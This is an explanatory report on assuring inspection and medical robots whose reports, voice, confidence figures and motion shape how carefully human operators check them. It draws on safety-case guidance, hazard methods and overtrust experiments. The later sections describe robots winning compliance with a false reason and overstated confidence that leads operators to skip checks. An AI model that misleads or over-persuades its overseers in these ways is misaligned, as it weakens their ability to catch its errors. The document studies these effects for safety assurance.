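# Assurance of robots that influence the humans who operate them

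## Robots, their operators and the safety case

Inspection robots carry cameras and other sensors into places where people cannot safely work, such as nuclear waste stores and chemical tanks. Many have a human operator who directs or watches the robot from somewhere safe, reads its reports, and is responsible for noticing when it goes wrong. Assurance means showing that this arrangement is safe enough, both before the robot goes in and for as long as it stays in service.

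The safety case for many of these robots relies partly on the operator stepping in when the robot errs. But the operator learns about the robot's errors largely from the robot. Its reports, movements, appearance and the tone of its messages can all affect how likely the operator is to check its work, regardless of whether the robot is right. The operator's check is therefore not independent of the robot, and a safety case that treats it as independent may overstate the safety of the whole system, sometimes by a large factor.

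An imaginary robot crawls around a building full of stored nuclear waste. At each container it photographs the welds, measures the radiation and sends a one-line report to an operator in a control room a few hundred metres away, saying whether the welds are sound or cracked. The operator can accept the report and act on it, or open the photographs and readings and judge from those. If the operator accepts a wrong report, a cracked container stays where it is, or a repair crew is exposed to radiation to mend a sound one.

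### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The licence for a British nuclear site legally requires the company to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for those inspectors issued in June 2026, divides the reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a checkable assertion. One of ONR's examples is that nuclear fuel stays intact as a barrier in normal running and in the faults that designers anticipate. An argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to the facts, and evidence is those facts, such as calculations, test results, operating experience or data on human performance.

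For the inspection robot, one claim might be that the operator catches nine out of ten wrong reports. The argument might be that the operator sees the same photographs as the robot, has time to study them and knows what a crack looks like. The evidence might be a trial in which operators reviewed a batch of reports containing deliberate errors. Setting out the claim this way makes it easy to see that the trial is poor evidence of how operators will perform during routine work in the robot's second year, because operators in the trial know they are looking for errors.

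British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even if it is already tolerable. If a further precaution is practical and proportionate, the company must take it or justify leaving it out. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a draft safety case along these lines for a hypothetical robot in a nuclear storage pond, with collision as the hazard.

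A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) analyses a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The hazard was the loss of a safe distance between the car and the pedestrian, and the collision was the accident that followed. The most obvious hazards for the inspection robot also involve collisions. But if the system includes the operator, it is in a hazardous state whenever the operator believes that a cracked weld is sound, even if the robot has touched nothing.

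Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements were the right ones. Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, suggest writing requirements in a formal, mathematical language where possible, because engineers can verify a design against an unambiguous requirement. This helps a great deal with verification but less with validation. If the requirement is that the robot attaches a confidence figure to every report, a test can verify this in an afternoon. Validation means finding out whether operators who see the figure catch more errors or stop looking whenever it reads 95%, and testing the robot by itself cannot show that.

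### Influence, trust and reliance

Influence, in the sense that matters for a safety case, is any change in a person's beliefs, attention or decisions that results from what a robot does, says, shows or looks like. Nobody need have intended it. The word also has a narrower use, for which *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) supplies a formal definition. A policy is a rule that turns what an agent has observed so far into its next action. The robot starts with some policy $\pi_R^0$ and the person with a baseline policy $\pi_H^0$. A new robot policy $\pi_R'$ counts as influential on two conditions:

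- the robot's expected total reward, meaning its score on its own objective, is higher under $\pi_R'$ than under $\pi_R^0$;
- the person, when dealing with $\pi_R'$, follows some policy other than $\pi_H^0$.

For example, a self-driving car might merge into an aggressive driver's lane so that the driver starts driving defensively and keeps to a safer speed.

The second condition, that the operator's policy changes, still applies in safety work, but the first, that the robot does better on its own objective, must be dropped. If a smooth voice or a tidy display leads the operator of the inspection robot to stop opening photographs, the operator's policy has changed even though the robot may do no better on its own objective than before. An accidental effect like this can do as much harm as a planned one, and is probably more likely to go unnoticed because nobody wrote it into the design.

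Trust is a person's attitude that the robot will do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does, such as acting on a report without checking it. People can rely on a robot they don't trust much, or trust a robot and rely on it little. For example, an operator who thinks the robot is mediocre at judging welds may still accept all forty of its reports because they have to be cleared before the end of the shift. A colleague who thinks the robot is excellent may still check its reports because a rule requires opening every photograph. A questionnaire would measure trust, while a log of mouse clicks would measure reliance. Reliance determines how many wrong reports get through.

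Calibration is how closely an operator's trust or reliance matches the robot's real performance. Overtrust is more trust than the performance warrants, and undertrust is less. Trust can match performance on average and still be wrong for each kind of task. For example, if a robot judges dry welds almost perfectly and wet ones badly, an operator who trusts it moderately on both trusts it too little on dry welds and too much on wet ones.

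Automation bias is a standing tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Relying on the machine may be sensible on a given occasion, but the tendency can persist even when the operator could settle the matter by opening a photograph with one click.

These ideas are a slightly awkward fit for robot safety as engineers have mostly practised it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that the field dealt mainly with physical limits, such as collisions and contact forces, until designers began to build robots around foundation models (large neural networks with broad, general training). They add a category of human-centred safety, which includes miscalibrated trust because it can lead people to perceive a robot's behaviour as unsafe. For a supervising operator, perceiving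 unsafe behaviour as safe is surely the worse error.

### The operator as a separate safeguard

The attention to physical limits goes back to factories, which traditionally made robots safe by shutting them away from people (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014, *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*). Engineers had to show that the isolation worked, which was usually much easier than showing that the robot was safe. By that standard a remote operator is very well protected, because the robot's arm cannot reach the control room, but the robot's reports still reach the operator and can influence them.

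Safety engineers divided the work on systems in which people made decisions with a machine's help. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a system as something that senses its surroundings, forms an understanding of them, decides and acts. In a traditional system, a person does the understanding and deciding, or oversees software that follows fixed rules, and the safety of those decisions is "primarily a human factors issue". Human factors specialists, who fit work and equipment to people, handle procedures, training, supervision and the design of screens and controls, while other engineers analyse the machine for broken sensors and faulty software. Osborne and colleagues add, in brackets, that the human side depends on the system's information being true. For robots that nobody oversees, they treat safe decisions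 as a purely technical matter. The inspection robot fits neither description well, because it does most of the understanding and the operator decides based on that understanding.

After this division of labour, the safety calculation counts the operator as a safeguard with a probability of failure. Engineers in the oil and chemical industries often do this by layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. They start with how often something goes wrong, such as a level controller failing once in ten years, and multiply by the probability that each layer of protection fails. If an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred, the accident should happen about once in ten thousand years.

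The one in ten has some official backing. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a low-integrity alarm function that includes an operator's response can reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten. Claims of more than ten fall under a stricter standard. (HSE sets no figure there for the reliability of the operator alone, and warns that estimating one takes expertise.)

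Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently, which is hard to show for people. Chambers (2016), an engineer at HSE's laboratory, explains the difficulty in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*. For a piece of equipment, the average probability of failure on demand is the rate of hidden dangerous failures times half the interval between tests. A valve that fails unnoticed once in fifty years and is tested every year has a probability of 0.01. For an operator, engineers use a human error probability in place of this figure. Chambers puts a question mark after that equation, and finds it difficult to establish whether operators stay as reliable as the analysts first estimated. Unlike a valve, whose chance of opening doesn't depend on the record of the gauge beside it, a person may well become less likely to check when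 the gauge has been right all year.

Chambers also lists situations in which HSE would refuse the credit, including when the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and display, or has other demands on their time. The first applies to the inspection robot, because the operator checks its reports against photographs from its own camera. If dirt on the lens hides a crack, neither the robot nor the operator will see it. A diagram of the equipment would show this dependence, but not the further one that the robot creates by influencing the operator's attention. That one would remain even if the site installed a separate camera, because an operator who has stopped opening pictures would not see the new ones either.

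Engineers can sometimes back up an operator with hardware. Until the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, tank filling relied on operators both to control the process and to guard against failures, by checking levels and answering alarms. Chambers notes that operators kept both jobs afterwards, but with an electromechanical device as the final layer of protection. This works because a simple device can sense when a tank is full. There is no equally simple device to detect when a robot has wrongly reported that a cracked weld is sound.

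British nuclear guidance comes close to describing the problem. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) allows a safety case to rely on an operator's action only if the operator has enough time, adequate information to diagnose the fault and suitable training, along with written procedures where the plant already exists. Analysts should also look for "Human - System Dependence", which arises when people may rely so heavily on automatic protection that they no longer perform their own safety actions reliably. The concept extends easily to an operator who relies on a robot's reports. But the analyst then needs to know how heavily the operator relies on them and whether that changes with the way the robot presents its findings, and training records and procedures don't show this. ONR lists poorly supported claims about the operator's ability to act appropriately and in time among the common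 symptoms of a weak safety case.

The Tempe crash shows how much a human safeguard can depend on the design of the machine and how the company runs it. Uber's car carried a safety driver, who was supposed to disengage the automation in an emergency and avoid a collision. Ryan Conmy and colleagues drew the accident as a bow-tie, a diagram with the dangerous event in the middle, its threats on the left, its outcomes on the right and barriers in between. The safety driver appears on both sides, because the driver could have intervened before or after the pedestrian was in the car's path. The driver was distracted. But Uber had also suppressed warnings because so many were false, had failed to monitor whether its drivers were doing the job, and had withdrawn a second safety driver after changing the interface so that one person could manage. These decisions directly affected the safety driver,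 even though the diagram shows the driver as a separate barrier. Ryan Conmy and colleagues call the interface between system and operator a key assurance issue, but they leave it out of their own analysis.

### How influence changes the sums

Back in the waste store, suppose the site sets a target of at most 2 undetected wrong reports in every 1,000. The robot is wrong in 1 report in 100. That is 10 in 1,000, five times too many. But the operator checks the reports and catches 90% of the errors, which leaves 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, and the arrangement passes with room to spare. (All these numbers are illustrative, although the 90% happens to correspond to the tenfold reduction in HSE's guidance.)

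Now suppose that the robot's manner, brisk and never in doubt, leads the operator to accept 60% of the reports unchecked. Every error among those gets through. Among the other 40% the operator still catches nine errors in ten. The share of reports that are wrong and undetected becomes

0.01 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.0064

or 6.4 in 1,000, more than three times the target. The robot is no less accurate than before. The operator, when looking, is no less sharp. An analyst who tested the robot's accuracy, and then separately tested how well the operator spots cracks in photographs, would get the same reassuring results as before.

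More generally, if *e* is the share of reports that are wrong, *a* the share that the operator accepts unchecked and *m* the share of errors that a check misses, the share of reports with undetected errors is *e*(*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*). With *a* at 0.6, the operator catches 36% of all errors instead of 90%, so the safeguard cuts the risk by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 10. To meet the target by improving the robot alone, its makers would have to reduce its errors from 10 in 1,000 reports to about 3. Even with only 30% of reports unchecked, undetected errors occur in 3.7 reports in 1,000, which is still above the target.

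The formula assumes that errors are as common among the reports the operator skips as among those the operator checks. A perfectly calibrated operator might skip only the kinds of report the robot never gets wrong. Leaving 60% unchecked would then do no harm, and the figure would stay at 1 in 1,000. At the other extreme, every error might fall among the skipped reports, perhaps because the robot sounds most confident about the welds it misjudges. The operator would then catch no errors, and the figure would be 10 in 1,000. The formula also counts missed cracks and false alarms together, although they do different kinds of harm, and it leaves out the operator who undertrusts the robot and overrules correct reports.

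The 60% figure is the least well supported. Someone would have to measure it for each robot and its operators, and it may be too pessimistic for well-trained nuclear staff. It is not absurd, though, because people in staged evacuations have followed a robot instead of leaving by the door they came in through.

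## Finding the ways influence can cause harm

Before anyone can measure how many reports an operator accepts unchecked, someone has to identify the ways the robot could change that number. Engineers have well-tried methods for listing hazards, but they designed most of them for pipes, valves and software. These methods need some adapting to identify hazards that consist of a person's false belief.

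### From outputs to decisions

The analyst starts by listing every channel through which the robot reaches the operator, and the decisions that each one feeds. The inspection robot has at least seven channels:

- Reports. The operator decides whether to open the photographs and whether to order a repair.
- Alarms, for high radiation or a fault in the robot. The operator decides whether to stop the job and keep people out of the building.
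- Confidence figures. The operator decides which reports to check first, or at all.
- Motion. The operator watches the robot's speed and route on a screen and decides whether to take over the controls.
- Gaze, which for this robot is the direction of its camera. The operator decides, mostly without noticing, which parts of a container to think about.
- Speech, if the robot has a voice. The operator decides how urgent a message is.
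- Silence. The operator decides that nothing needs attention.

The interface specification will include the robot's reports, alarms and confidence figures, because they were designed as messages, but it may leave out other ways the robot influences the operator. For example, if the robot halts for four seconds beside a weld because the network is slow, the operator may well think it is inspecting the weld carefully. An analyst who works only from the design documents will miss this, and would do better to spend a few shifts in the control room watching what the operator looks at.

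It also matters who receives each message. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) work through an imaginary accident in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls at home and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot had lost its connection to the hub that linked it to the sensors in her flat. It had asked aloud for help several times, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. One recommendation is that the robot should alert a maintenance engineer instead.

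For each pairing of a channel with a decision, the analyst asks how an incorrect output could lead to the wrong decision, and how a correct output could. The second question is easy to forget, but an operator who has already heard thirty false alarms may ignore a real one. Seven channels and, say, five decisions make 35 pairings and 70 questions, and most teams will run out of ideas long before they reach the end.

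### Guide words

Chemical engineers met the same difficulty in the 1960s and developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team combines each part of a design with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than". When the team applies "no" to a cooling pipe, it asks what would happen if the flow stopped. It then writes down possible causes, consequences, existing protection and any change it recommends. The guide words are crude, but using them makes people consider failures they didn't already have in mind.

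Later versions apply the words to exchanges of information, or to interactions between people and robots, as Guiochet (2016) did in a method that treats human activity as one source of hazard. Suppose the exchange is the robot's report that a weld is sound. "No" means the report never arrives, and the operator may assume there was nothing to report. "More" could be a report whose 95% confidence figure and neatly labelled picture give more assurance than the robot's record on wet welds supports. "Late" could mean the report arrives with 39 others, ten minutes before the end of the shift.

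"Other than" is the most useful of the four guide words here. Most obviously, the report could be wrong and the weld cracked. But the report could also be correct, and the operator could take it to cover the whole container when the robot has examined only one side. An ordinary HAZOP would miss this second case because it looks for departures from what the designer intended, and the report was as intended. To find hazards of influence, the team has to apply each guide word again to what the operator takes the output to mean.

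In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) build this into their guide words. They study the ethical hazards of assistive robots, which help people, often old or frail, with everyday life. Menon, Holthaus and Lakatos (2024) point out that designers may give such robots behaviour meant specifically to build trust, so some of the influence is deliberate. X-HAZOP has two parts. In CHAZOP, a group uses guide words to improve a written description of the robot until people without technical training can follow it. In EHAZOP, a group takes the robot's functions, physical design and degree of autonomy, and asks what would happen if each were more, less, earlier, later, or otherwise different from what the user expects.

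Five university researchers tried EHAZOP with a humanoid robot called ARI, and thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 tried it with a smaller one called Pepper. They considered a robot that reminds people to take their medicine, offers a video call to someone who seems lonely, and suggests stretches after a long spell without movement. Several of the hazards they found could occur in a control room. A user might start to trust the medicine robot with wider medical matters, believe it is monitoring them when it isn't, see it as an authority figure, or stop trusting it to do its job. The participants also described an "erosion of confidence", in which the robot's prompts lead people to question their own feelings. Similarly, an operator who thinks a weld looks cracked could start to doubt what they see if the robot keeps reporting the weld as sound.

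It's hard to tell how much the guide words contributed. Neither group had time to use all of them. Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method, but this is only their opinion. Menon and colleagues expect the method to be hard to extend to industrial and safety-critical robots, partly because end users may understand little about what those robots do. Rainer's website, *Stories and Computing*, recommends EHAZOP only for robots that deal with the public. This seems too cautious for the inspection robot, because its operators know it well and could take part in the workshop.

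### What BS 8611 lists

BSI, Britain's national standards body, already covers some of these hazards in BS 8611, a standard that gives guidance on the ethical design and use of robots. The current edition replaced *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) in March 2023. In its summary of the current edition, BSI (2023) describes ethical hazards as broader than physical ones because they include psychological and social hazards.

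According to Winfield and colleagues, the 2016 edition of the standard listed 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. BSI revised the table of hazards in 2023. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) names four hazards from the current edition: inappropriate trust in the robot, deception, anthropomorphisation (treating the robot as a person) and robot addiction. The EHAZOP hazards that Menon and colleagues matched to the standard also include loss of trust, dehumanisation, lack of privacy, lack of informed consent, and loss of human autonomy and control. They found no entry in the standard for erosion of confidence.

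The entry on trust in the old edition of BS 8611 needs careful reading because people still cite it. The entry concerned a robot's inappropriate trust of a human, and the associated risk was malign or inadequate human control, as MachineBuilding.net reported in *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017). This is the opposite of an operator trusting a robot too readily.

BS 8611 can help an analyst think of hazards, but it carries little weight in a safety case. It is guidance, and the foreword to the 2016 edition ruled out claims of compliance. BSI leaves safety to other standards, and Menon and Rainer note that no law requires anyone to show that they have dealt adequately with ethical hazards. They also find little in the standard on how its hazards apply to other safety-critical fields. For the waste store, an analyst should probably move overtrust and deception from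 the ethical list to the safety list. If an operator believes a wrong report and leaves a cracked container in place, nuclear safety law applies, even if the hazard is listed as ethical in the standard.

### The operator as a controller

While guide words start from the robot's outputs, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the decisions. It assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, including the operator, that give commands and receive feedback. The operator's commands include accepting a report, ordering a repair and taking over the robot, and most of the operator's feedback is the robot's outputs. This feedback shapes the operator's mental picture of the process, which may be wrong, and the operator chooses commands based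 on that picture.

For each command, the analyst asks whether it could cause harm if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is not safe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. For example, an operator might fail to take over the controls when the robot is heading for a container, take over when it is steering safely round debris, take over too late, or hand back control before the robot is clear. The analyst then looks for causes, such as missing or delayed feedback, a mistaken understanding of the situation or faulty written instructions, and derives requirements to deal with them.

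The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy publishes guidance on this for several industries. In *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, Lesage applies STPA to collaborative robots, which work beside people in factories, and includes the operator in the control structure. The unsafe actions he lists include the robot grabbing a component before the operator has let go. They also include a failure to train the operator, who may then not recognise the robot's cues or know which areas are safe.

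Lesage also describes weaknesses in the method. STPA has no test of whether the list of unsafe actions is complete, and going through every combination produces a very large number of actions and causes. A more important weakness for influence is that the context of an unsafe action does not include anyone's beliefs about the state of the system. An analyst would write "the operator accepts the report when the weld is cracked" and consider what the operator believed only later, as a possible cause, if at all.

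The remedy is to include the operator's belief in the context from the start. The weld is either cracked or sound, and the operator believes it is one or the other, which makes four combinations. For each of the two in which the belief is wrong, the analyst works back through the seven channels to find which outputs, including correct ones, could have produced that belief.

York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has a separate guidance page, *3.1.8 Human/machine interactions*, on identifying the sources of deviations from required behaviour that result from interactions between people and the system. In July 2026, its practical guidance section still read "To be determined". Its parent page, *3.1 Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, suggests standard methods such as HAZOP, so an engineer has to work out how to apply them to people.

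### A worked case from breast screening

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of method to MammoBot, a research prototype with two robotic arms that supports patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Radiographers can't hold these patients up because of the radiation. As in the waste store, radiation keeps a person at a distance, and that person approves the robot's next step partly based on what the robot reports.

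The team first drew the whole procedure as a diagram, with help from radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with spinal injuries. The diagram contained eight actions, such as working out the patient's posture or taking the X-ray, and ten decision points. The team then applied a relative of HAZOP called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Commission" means something happens when it shouldn't, and "value" means the information or physical output is wrong. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and lawyers took part, and graded each deviation as high, medium, low or mere annoyance.

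For example, applying "early" to arm positioning produced the hazard that the arms start moving before anyone has confirmed the patient is ready. The team graded this hazard high and recommended keeping the motors off until the patient is ready, the system has validated the posture and the operator has agreed. Timing hazards came up repeatedly, especially where the patient, the radiographer and the robot had to coordinate closely.

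The team then used STPA on the human side alone. They found 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, 19 of them graded high, and seven common errors that could occur at any stage. A patient might move before the robot has returned to its resting position. A radiographer might skip the warnings from the robot's self-check, or approve a planned movement without reviewing the safety margins. Overtrust, over-reliance or automation bias is listed as a cause of four of the 35 actions and also appears among the common errors. Alert fatigue, in which people stop responding after too many warnings, is listed as a cause of two more actions.

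The proposed remedies for overtrust vary widely in strength. A radiographer might trust the setup and skip verification, so the team recommended blocking the robot until the checks are complete. This works however trusting the radiographer is. Automation bias might also lead the radiographer to miss an unsafe movement. The team listed redundant sensing as protection against this, but otherwise recommended encouraging human oversight. For overtrust in general, it recommended independent monitoring and human confirmation. A radiographer who has stopped checking can confirm without looking, so confirmation adds little unless something makes the person look first.

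The team counted the radiographer's review as one of the protections against a wrongly detected posture, but found in the STPA that radiographers might accept an unstable posture because they trust the automation. Anyone who uses the method should return to the guide-word table after the STPA and give less weight to every protection that depends on the person the robot influences.

Stefanakos and colleagues refined all 19 of the system's original requirements and added eight. One new requirement is that the display must show when an automated judgement is still provisional. They based the analysis on a model of the procedure and on expert opinion, and they describe the results as a starting point for testing. Nobody has yet measured how often radiographers overtrust MammoBot, or whether the new display would help.

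### Hazards for the inspection robot

The same steps give a list like this for the waste store. It is far from complete, but it has at least one hazard for most of the channels.

| Channel | Guide word and deviation | What the operator does | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Other than: the robot reports a cracked weld as sound | Accepts the report without opening the photographs | A cracked container stays in place |
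| Report | Late: forty reports arrive just before the end of the shift | Accepts them all to clear the queue | Several wrong reports get through together |
| Confidence figure | More: the robot shows 95% for wet welds, which it judges badly | Checks the dry welds and skips the wet ones | Most errors fall among the unchecked reports |
| Speech | More: an urgent voice describes a reflection as a crack | Sends a repair crew at once | Workers take a radiation dose for nothing |
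| Motion | Other than: a slow network makes the robot linger at a weld | Takes the pause for a careful inspection and doesn't check | A crack goes unnoticed |
| Silence | No: the robot skips a container and sends nothing | Assumes that the robot found nothing wrong | Nobody inspects the container |
| Alarm | More: the robot raises dozens of false radiation alarms | Ignores a genuine one | People enter a contaminated area |
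| Motion | Other than: the robot leaves its route to avoid debris that the operator can't see | Takes over and steers it back | The robot hits the debris or a container |

In the last two rows, the harm comes from too little trust. These cases are easy to leave out because people naturally think of an operator stepping in as the safe option. The robot was right to detour round the debris, and a test of the robot alone would count the detour as a success.

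The table also helps to show what someone would have to measure. The late reports and the lingering robot raise the share of reports that the operator accepts unchecked, which was 60% in the earlier example. The misplaced 95% is worse because it concentrates the errors among the unchecked reports, so most errors could get through even if the operator leaves only a modest share of reports unchecked. The skipped container doesn't enter the calculation because there is no report to be wrong.

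A remedy for one row can make another worse. In *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, York's guidance for social care, Menon discusses robots that remind people to take medicine or turn off the oven. These robots rely on the person to act, so they achieve nothing if their owners ignore them or switch them off. Menon argues that this becomes more likely as a robot loses social credibility, a measure of how well it obeys the social norms of its surroundings, such as how often it may interrupt. If its credibility falls below a "disengagement threshold", the robot should drop, delay or soften its less important alerts so that people still heed the critical ones.

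Holding back minor alerts would probably help with the ignored alarms in the waste store. But the robot's silence would no longer mean that it has nothing to report, and the operator may not know this. The team would have to return to the silence row and reconsider how the operator will interpret silence. It would also have to decide which alerts are minor, and Uber's suppression of warnings before the Tempe crash shows how harmful a wrong decision can be.

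### What the methods miss

None of these methods shows how often a hazard will occur. A team can agree that operators might accept forty reports to clear a queue, but discussion can't establish whether they do so once a year or every week. The gradings in the mammography study are judgements of how serious each outcome would be, so they don't show which hazards matter most in practice.

The methods also cover only one exchange or command at a time. A smooth voice, a tidy report and a high confidence figure might each have a small effect on how carefully an operator checks the robot's work, but a large effect together. An analyst can add combinations by hand, but their number grows very quickly with the number of features.

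The most serious omission is slow change. If the robot's thousandth report is identical to its first, every guide word will produce the same answers for both, even though the person reading the thousandth has seen hundreds of correct ones. "Early" and "late" don't cover this because they refer to the timing of a single event. Winfield and colleagues quote an older analysis of industrial robot accidents, according to which many people "become complacent after a long successful exposure to dangerous items". In breast screening, a patient would meet MammoBot only once every three years, but a radiographer might use it every week. The list of radiographers' errors is nevertheless the same for a newcomer as for someone with two years' practice.

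People can think of slow changes without a guide word to prompt them. The EHAZOP groups suggested that users might come to prefer the robot's company to other people's, or lose the ability to notice when their bodies need exercise. A team could encourage such suggestions by repeating the analysis for an operator in the first week, the sixth month and the second year, and by asking about sequences of events, such as an alarm that follows 200 false ones, as well as single events. The team would still be guessing what the operator will be like at each stage, and its guesses will be least reliable before the robot enters service, when it has to write the first safety case.

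## How often people follow a robot that is wrong

Analysts can work out that an operator might accept a robot's wrong report, but they need experiments to find out how often people do. Several of the most striking experiments concern emergencies, in which people must decide quickly while a robot tells them what to do. Emergencies differ in many ways from a shift in a control room, so the results can't be used directly in the calculation for the waste store. But they show that a robot can change a large share of people's decisions, and they suggest which features of the robot matter.

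### A mock fire

Researchers at Georgia Tech staged a fire in a building with a guide robot. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher controlled a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. The robot led each participant to a conference room, but in some cases it first entered the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice. The participant closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and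 the robot, which now had red lights and white arms that pointed to an exit at the back of the building. The participant could instead leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

The samples are small. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot they have seen fail, the true rate could still be as low as about 80%. Even that rate would worry anyone who relies on people to notice a faulty machine.

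A more serious problem is that the robot may not have been wrong when people followed it. It pointed to the back exit, and the smoke was in the hallway that led to the other exit, so following it was not obviously foolish. All 26 participants had a robot to follow, so we can't tell how many would have chosen the back exit without one. The experiment shows that people will follow a robot that was wrong earlier, which is different from an operator accepting a report that is false when the robot gives it.

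Some smaller follow-up trials come closer to this. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told participants it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for more instructions and three took the marked exit. Subtracting the original 26 leaves 16 people in the follow-up trials, of whom 11 followed the robot, two waited and three left by the marked exit. Even when the robot directed them to the dark room, most participants did not go back the way they had come.

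According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. This is a concern for the waste store, because a wrong report about a weld usually looks just like a right one, and an operator would have to open the photograph to notice the error.

### Similar emergencies on a screen

The result surprised the researchers partly because their earlier work had suggested the opposite. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people online to find their way out of a simulated office building against the clock. Each person did this twice, in different mazes, and chose each time whether to use a robot guide. A robot that was slow or got stuck in the first round performed equally badly in the second. After a bad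 first round, 53% of people reported less trust in the robot, and 50% did so in a version that presented the task as an emergency. People's reported trust also correlated fairly closely with their choice to use the robot (0.745, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

The maze and the mock fire differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. In the maze, people chose at a keyboard between rounds, after the robot had slowed them down on the task they were about to repeat. In the mock fire, they chose with an alarm sounding and a real robot in front of them. Wagner (2021) argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that results from simulated evacuations need support from real-world experiments, because people under threat may respond to a robot quite differently from people in a laboratory.

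Simulations are still useful for comparing versions of a robot that differ in only one respect. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) used one to test whether people are more likely to follow a robot that gives a reason. The robot first led each participant to a meeting room, making an unnecessary figure of eight around some office cubicles on the way. Then an emergency began, a timer counted down, and a crowd of animated people ran to the left while the robot pointed to the right. The robot showed each participant one of four messages, with about 60 participants per message. The comparison group, which saw no message, came from an earlier experiment in the same virtual building.

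| The robot's message | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

More people followed the robot with each successive message, but some of the increases are small enough to be chance. The last two messages persuaded significantly more people than silence did, and the message about the closest exit persuaded significantly more than a bare request. "Because I am a robot" gives no useful information, and Nayyar and colleagues worry that even an empty reason can persuade people. Their data don't establish this, since 25% is not reliably different from 22%, or even from 12%.

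The result for the closest exit is more troubling because the robot's reason was false. The two exits were equally far away, and participants couldn't see the other one to compare. Twice as many people followed the robot as after a bare request. A second experiment, with 116 people, tested a much longer explanation in which the robot described its camera and its knowledge of the building. This persuaded no more people than the short explanation (39% against 42%), and people took about seven seconds longer to get out.

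Designers often add reasons to a robot's reports so that the operator can judge them better. A report that a weld is "sound, because its edge is unbroken" gives the operator something to check. It might also make the operator less likely to check it, and the evacuation result suggests that this could happen when the reason is untrue. A trial of such reports would therefore have to include wrong reports with plausible reasons.

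### Advice that contradicts a person's own judgement

The danger discussed so far is that people don't check the robot's reports. An operator who opens the photograph and thinks the weld is cracked still has to decide whether to accept the robot's report that it is sound.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a disagreement of this kind. Participants played someone in charge of an armed drone. In each of twelve rounds they saw eight aerial photographs, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were. The robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

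The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Its advice was random, and it disagreed with them in half the rounds. The first experiment used 135 students in a laboratory, and the second used 423 American adults online.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
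| Were right at first | 72% | 65% |
| Were right after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

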